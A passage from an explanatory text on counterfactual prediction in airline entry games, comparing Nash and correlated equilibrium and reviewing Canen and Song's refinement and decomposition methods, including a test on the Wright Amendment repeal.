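The two concepts can give prediction intervals with the same ends even if their predictions differ at the true parameter value. Suppose that at one value in the identified set, the model predicts that 26% of markets are unserved under both concepts. At another, it predicts 12% under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and anything from 12% to 20% under correlated equilibrium. The upper end of the interval is 26% under both concepts, but if the second value is the true one, their predictions differ by up to eight percentage points. Data that ruled out the first value would reveal this difference.

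Comparing intervals from before and after a change can also hide a difference in what the two concepts imply about the effect of the change. Under pure equilibrium, a market is unserved only if neither group could make money there alone, so removing one group can never bring service to it. Under correlated equilibrium, removing one group might bring service, because signals can leave a route with m = d = 1 empty a third of the time, but an airline with no potential rival will always fly it.

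Another limitation is that Kline and Tamer estimated the parameters under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, whichever concept they used for the predictions. In the example from the previous section, where 3% of routes had two airlines, the competitive effect was 0.94 under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium but anywhere from 0.94 to 2.95 under correlated equilibrium. Suppose a subsidy raises airline 2's profit from entering by 1 on every route. With an effect of 0.94, pure-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts that both airlines will fly 9.1% of routes, but with an effect of 2.95, almost no route would be profitable for both at once, even after the subsidy. An economist who assumed correlated equilibrium from the start would therefore have to predict that the share of routes with both airlines could be anywhere from nearly 0% to at least 9.1%.

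In Koh's study of burger chains, by contrast, using a stricter solution concept for estimation shrank the identified set to at most 5% of its volume under the weaker one. The choice of concept may therefore matter much more for estimating profits than for predicting entry from profits already estimated, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

Grouping the airlines also removes some of the ways in which the concepts can differ. If Southwest and Spirit are the only airlines on a route, the model counts them as one entrant, so it leaves out any coordination between them. With three or more separate airlines, private signals could raise the industry's highest possible profit, and some simulated markets might have no pure equilibrium. No study of three or more separate airlines appears to have reported predictions under both concepts, so it is unknown whether the predictions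 would still agree.

The figures are also averages over many markets, so they suit a national subsidy programme. But a city that wants to know whether it will keep its only air service may be in one of the few markets where the two concepts disagree.

### Choosing parameter values that make selection matter less

*Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (Canen and Song, 2021) proposes a method that economists could use when an identified set gives wide predictions. The method focuses on the parameter values whose predictions change least when the selection rule changes slightly. In an entry game, these are the values that make the multiplicity region smallest.

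This should also bring the two solution concepts closer together, because they can disagree only in that region. But it does not make the chosen values more likely to be true. In the example with 3% duopolies, assuming pure equilibrium, equal competitive effects of 0.94 put 10.7% of routes in the region. Effects of 0.58 and 1.24 put only 8.6% there, which is the minimum, so the method would choose those two values, in either order. They fit the data only if one particular airline gets every contested route, and there may be no reason to believe that. Canen and Song stress that every value in the identified set fits the data equally well, and that a smaller set of chosen values does not mean the data are more informative.

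### Predicting without computing equilibria

Sometimes an economist can avoid choosing a solution concept. Suppose a law restricts flights on some routes and the government plans to repeal it. The economist can measure how often each airline flies otherwise similar unrestricted routes and predict the same frequencies for the restricted routes after the repeal. Labour economists often make predictions this way, but it is risky in a game because a new policy may lead firms to change their strategies.

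*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2026) shows when the method is valid. If the firms have the same profits and the same information in two markets, the markets have the same equilibria. If the firms also choose among those equilibria in the same way before and after the policy, each outcome will be as common on the newly unrestricted routes as on the comparable routes today. The argument works for both correlated equilibrium and Nash equilibrium, so the economist does not have to know whether private signals affect entry. But any such signals must influence firms in the same way after the policy as before.

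The policy must also change only something that all the firms can observe, and comparable markets must already exist. If some of those markets don't exist, the method gives a range, because the probability of entry in them could be anything from 0 to 1. The method cannot predict the effect of changing the set of potential entrants, so it does not cover the two cases in which Kline and Tamer remove a group of airlines.

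Canen and Song simulated a two-firm game to see what happens if the selection rule changes. In one test, each firm got half of the contested markets before the policy, and firm 1 got all of them afterwards. Firm 1's true entry rate could then fall outside the predicted range, especially when the policy was small. When the rule changed only mildly and few markets had several equilibria, the error stayed below three percentage points.

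They then tested the method on the Wright Amendment, a law restricting flights from Dallas Love Field that Ciliberto and Tamer had studied. After its repeal in 2014, they could compare predictions based on the old data with what the airlines did in 2015. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of 81 affected markets that each airline served. One version of the method assumes that entry depends linearly on market characteristics, and the other allows any smooth relationship.

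| Airline | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3.0 | 12.8 | 46.3 | −4 |
| Delta | −2.3 | 17.4 | 49.9 | 46 |
| Southwest | 50.8 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 47.1 |
| United | −0.9 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 0 |

Both versions predicted Southwest's expansion well and were close for United. For American, the straight-line version was nearly exact, while the flexible one predicted an increase that did not happen. Ciliberto and Tamer did not assume that the selection rule stayed the same, so their figures are only upper limits. All four actual changes are below those limits, but a limit of 46 percentage points is little help in predicting American's slight reduction in service.

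Both versions' predictions for Delta were far off. Canen and Song suggest that Delta may have changed between the two dates, since it completed its acquisition of Northwest in 2010. The definition of a market may also have contributed to the error. Delta flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, but the data count every connecting destination beyond Atlanta as a separate market. A single decision to fly to Atlanta could therefore appear as entry into dozens of markets, while the method treats each market as a separate game.

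The repeal also came with an agreement to reduce the number of gates at Love Field. This could have changed which airlines were able to enter and the profits they expected. Any of these changes could have produced Delta's surge, and so could a change in how the airlines settled which of them would fly contested routes. The entry figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.
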